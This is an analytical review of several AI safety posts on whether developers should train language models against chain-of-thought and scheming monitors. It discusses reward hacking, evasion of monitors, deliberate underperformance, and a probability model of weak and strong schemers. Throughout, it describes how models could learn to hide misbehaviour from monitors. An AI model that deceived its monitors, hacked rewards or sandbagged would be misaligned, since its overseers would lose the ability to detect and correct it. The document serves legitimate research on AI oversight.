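*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using more monitors in training. It recommends holding some out, but says it is plausible that, if the monitors are diverse enough, developers could train against all of them and still be much more likely to get good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model failed to use its reasoning to get past an output monitor and a reasoning monitor at the same time. It also relies on the finding that accurate lie detectors tend to produce honest models.

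The post also repeats Josh Levy's objection to the 2025 OpenAI experiment that did much to discredit training on the CoT. The monitor in that experiment read the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model only had to make its reasoning look honest. If the monitor had read both, honest work might have been the easier option.

A monitor's accuracy may not be the only thing that determines how well training against it works. In an experiment by ariaw and colleagues, which the Aether post describes, a model solved programming problems with access to the function that evaluated its answers. A penalty from a probe that was only about 80% accurate during training eliminated reward hacking, while a perfect monitor that the researchers had deliberately degraded to 90% accuracy did worse. The researchers speculate that the probe detected early signs of hacking, but they also saw signs of evasion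 in a minority of runs.

Using diverse monitors makes successful evasion rarer but doesn't reduce the reward for it. If three monitors each miss 10% of hacks independently, one hack in a thousand gets past all three. A training run with a million attempted hacks would then contain about a thousand undetected ones for reinforcement learning to strengthen. The hope is that the penalties make the model honest before it finds enough undetected hacks to learn from, which depends on the monitors' misses being independent.

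One commenter on the post objects that only a held-out measurement can show whether good behaviour is the more likely result. The commenter says developers who train without one should admit that things are desperate enough to "break glass in case of emergency". The reply is that developers can also judge which outcome a training setup favours by thinking it through. It includes an admittedly imperfect analogy, that parents don't usually avoid teaching their children good behaviour in some situations just to have a test of their upbringing. Thinking through the setup seems a weak substitute for measurement, given how hard the Aether results were to predict.

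Targeted changes are a more promising part of the policy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes that when a language-model judge detects misbehaviour, it should describe what went wrong at several levels of generality. The developer would then draw general principles from the description and train the model on them, perhaps by deliberative alignment. A principle such as "do what the user meant, even if the tests would accept less" also covers hacks that the judge would miss. According to the post, it is uncertain whether the data for deliberative alignment could easily be adapted to any problem a monitor finds.

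A penalty is one of several possible responses, and they leave different openings for hiding:

| Response to a detection | What the model learns from | How hiding could still spread |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the attempt | The monitor's verdict | Undetected misbehaviour earns more |
| Discard the attempt | The attempts that remain | Undetected misbehaviour stays in the data |
| Fix the flaw in the task | A task with one fewer loophole | Loopholes the monitor misses stay open |
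| Teach a general principle | Examples that apply the principle | The model may recite the principle without following it |

Inoculation prompting doesn't need a detector, because nobody has to identify which attempts were bad. During training, the developer asks for the bad behaviour in the prompt, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and doesn't adopt it generally. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* admits that inviting misbehaviour feels "a little sketchy".

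The post also supports training away careless work and reward hacking more than it supports training away scheming, in which a model hides that it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It says a company that catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it. A commenter worries that if companies train on the CoT to fix everyday product problems, the evidence of scheming may be gone by the time they need it.

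Training on many detectors assumes that escaping one doesn't make it easier to escape the others. A warning sign would be a model that passes a strong and varied set of monitors after training, while hidden tests of its code show that it is still hacking. For a targeted change, the warning sign would be fewer detections without fewer hacks. In both cases, the developer needs a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't come from the monitors.

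### When filtering makes matters worse

*When should we train against a scheming monitor* offers a simple way to reason about these choices. It divides the models that training might produce into three types. An aligned model behaves as its developers want. A weak schemer is misaligned, but the monitor detects its scheming at least sometimes. A strong schemer is misaligned and evades the monitor. Before any training against the monitor, the three types have probabilities *P*<sub>A</sub>, *P*<sub>W</sub> and *P*<sub>S</sub>.

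Suppose that training against the monitor eliminates weak schemers and does nothing else. The probability of a strong schemer becomes

*P*<sub>S</sub>′ = *P*<sub>S</sub> / (*P*<sub>A</sub> + *P*<sub>S</sub>)

If 60% of models are aligned, 30% are weak schemers that the monitor catches and 10% are strong schemers that it misses, removing the weak schemers lowers the chance of a misaligned model from 40% to about 14% (0.1 / 0.7). But the monitor can't detect any of the misaligned models that remain.

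Whether this is an improvement depends on what the developer would have done with a weak schemer. Suppose the developer would have deployed it anyway, and that the average harm is 1 from a strong schemer and *d* from a weak one. The expected harm is 0.10 + 0.30*d* before filtering and about 0.14 after it, so filtering helps if *d* is above roughly 0.14. If the developer would never deploy a model it had caught scheming, a weak schemer does no harm, so *d* is zero and filtering raises the expected harm from 0.10 to about 0.14. In return, the developer has a model to release in the 30% of cases where it would otherwise have had none.

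Discarding each detected schemer and restarting training doesn't avoid this selection. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that doing so is also a perfect filter, provided the attempts are independent. The arithmetic behind MacDermott's argument for discarding models gives the same 86% and 14%.

Training may do more than filter, since it can also change what kind of model results. The post represents this with a coefficient *R*, which is the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training divided by the same ratio before it. If *R* is 1, training only filters. Above 1 it favours aligned models, and below 1 it favours strong schemers. The probability of a strong schemer is then

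*P*<sub>S</sub>′ = *P*<sub>S</sub> / (*R* · *P*<sub>A</sub> + *P*<sub>S</sub>)

This is no higher than *P*<sub>S</sub> when *R* · *P*<sub>A</sub> + *P*<sub>S</sub> is at least 1. The three original probabilities add up to 1, so the condition simplifies to

*R* ≥ 1 + *P*<sub>W</sub> / *P*<sub>A</sub>

In the 60/30/10 example, *R* has to be at least 1.5:

| *R* | Aligned after training | Strong schemer after training |
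|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

In the post's own, less favourable example, a developer tests several release candidates and finds that about 60% are weak schemers. If strong schemers make up less than 10%, at least 30% are aligned, and *R* may have to be as high as 3. The post argues that there is little evidence that training would generalise that well, so it recommends against training in this case.

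The more candidates a monitor catches, therefore, the more cautious a developer should be about training on it, because there are more weak schemers that training could turn into strong ones. According to the post, if all the examples of bad behaviour come from one candidate, having more of them may instead make it clearer what the model should avoid.

Estimating *R* is the hard part. The post suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others that seem uncorrelated, but says the result might not carry over to behaviour nobody measured. As a commenter notes, researchers can't, by definition, build a strong schemer to practise on, because nobody could confirm that it was one. In practice the two types aren't clearly separated, and researchers would have to work with models whose scheming is very hard, but not impossible, to detect.

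Spillover matters here because a "strong" schemer is one that a particular monitor can't detect. Suppose the developer also has a held-out monitor that catches half of the strong schemers and never flags an aligned model. After filtering, the chance of a schemer is 14%, and discarding the models that the held-out monitor flags lowers it to about 8%. If training has also made strong schemers undetectable by the held-out monitor, the chance stays at 14%, but the developer still believes it is about 8%.

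This is close to the main objection in the comments, which is that training on a monitor means "killing a relevant measurement device". The commenter doubts that developers currently have enough uncorrelated monitors to estimate *R*. Companies also have an incentive to claim success, and that claim is harder to challenge when the most obvious way to check it no longer works. By default, the commenter would keep monitors as far from training as possible.

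The post replies that some misbehaviour, such as deliberate underperformance on research tasks, is frequent and does little harm each time. A developer learns little from seeing the same failure again, and removing it could make the model more useful for safety research. The post also allows for training at a low *R* if other controls would contain a strong schemer, or if the developer is about to hand over so much responsibility that even a weak schemer would be catastrophic.

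*Should you train against the monitor?* argues that the decision depends on timing. It predicts that safety will depend less on monitoring and more on alignment as AI advances, and suggests that developers gradually begin training on monitors as this happens. If a company could deploy only one model, the post gives about a 35% chance that the company should have trained it against the monitor, but calls this "Not a robust opinion at all".

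The filtering model seems to support this, but for an uncomfortable reason. If better hiding changed the starting probabilities from 60/30/10 to 60/10/30, the required *R* would fall from 1.5 to about 1.2 because there would be fewer weak schemers to convert. Training against the monitor would then be easier to justify, even though the chance of an undetectable schemer had tripled.
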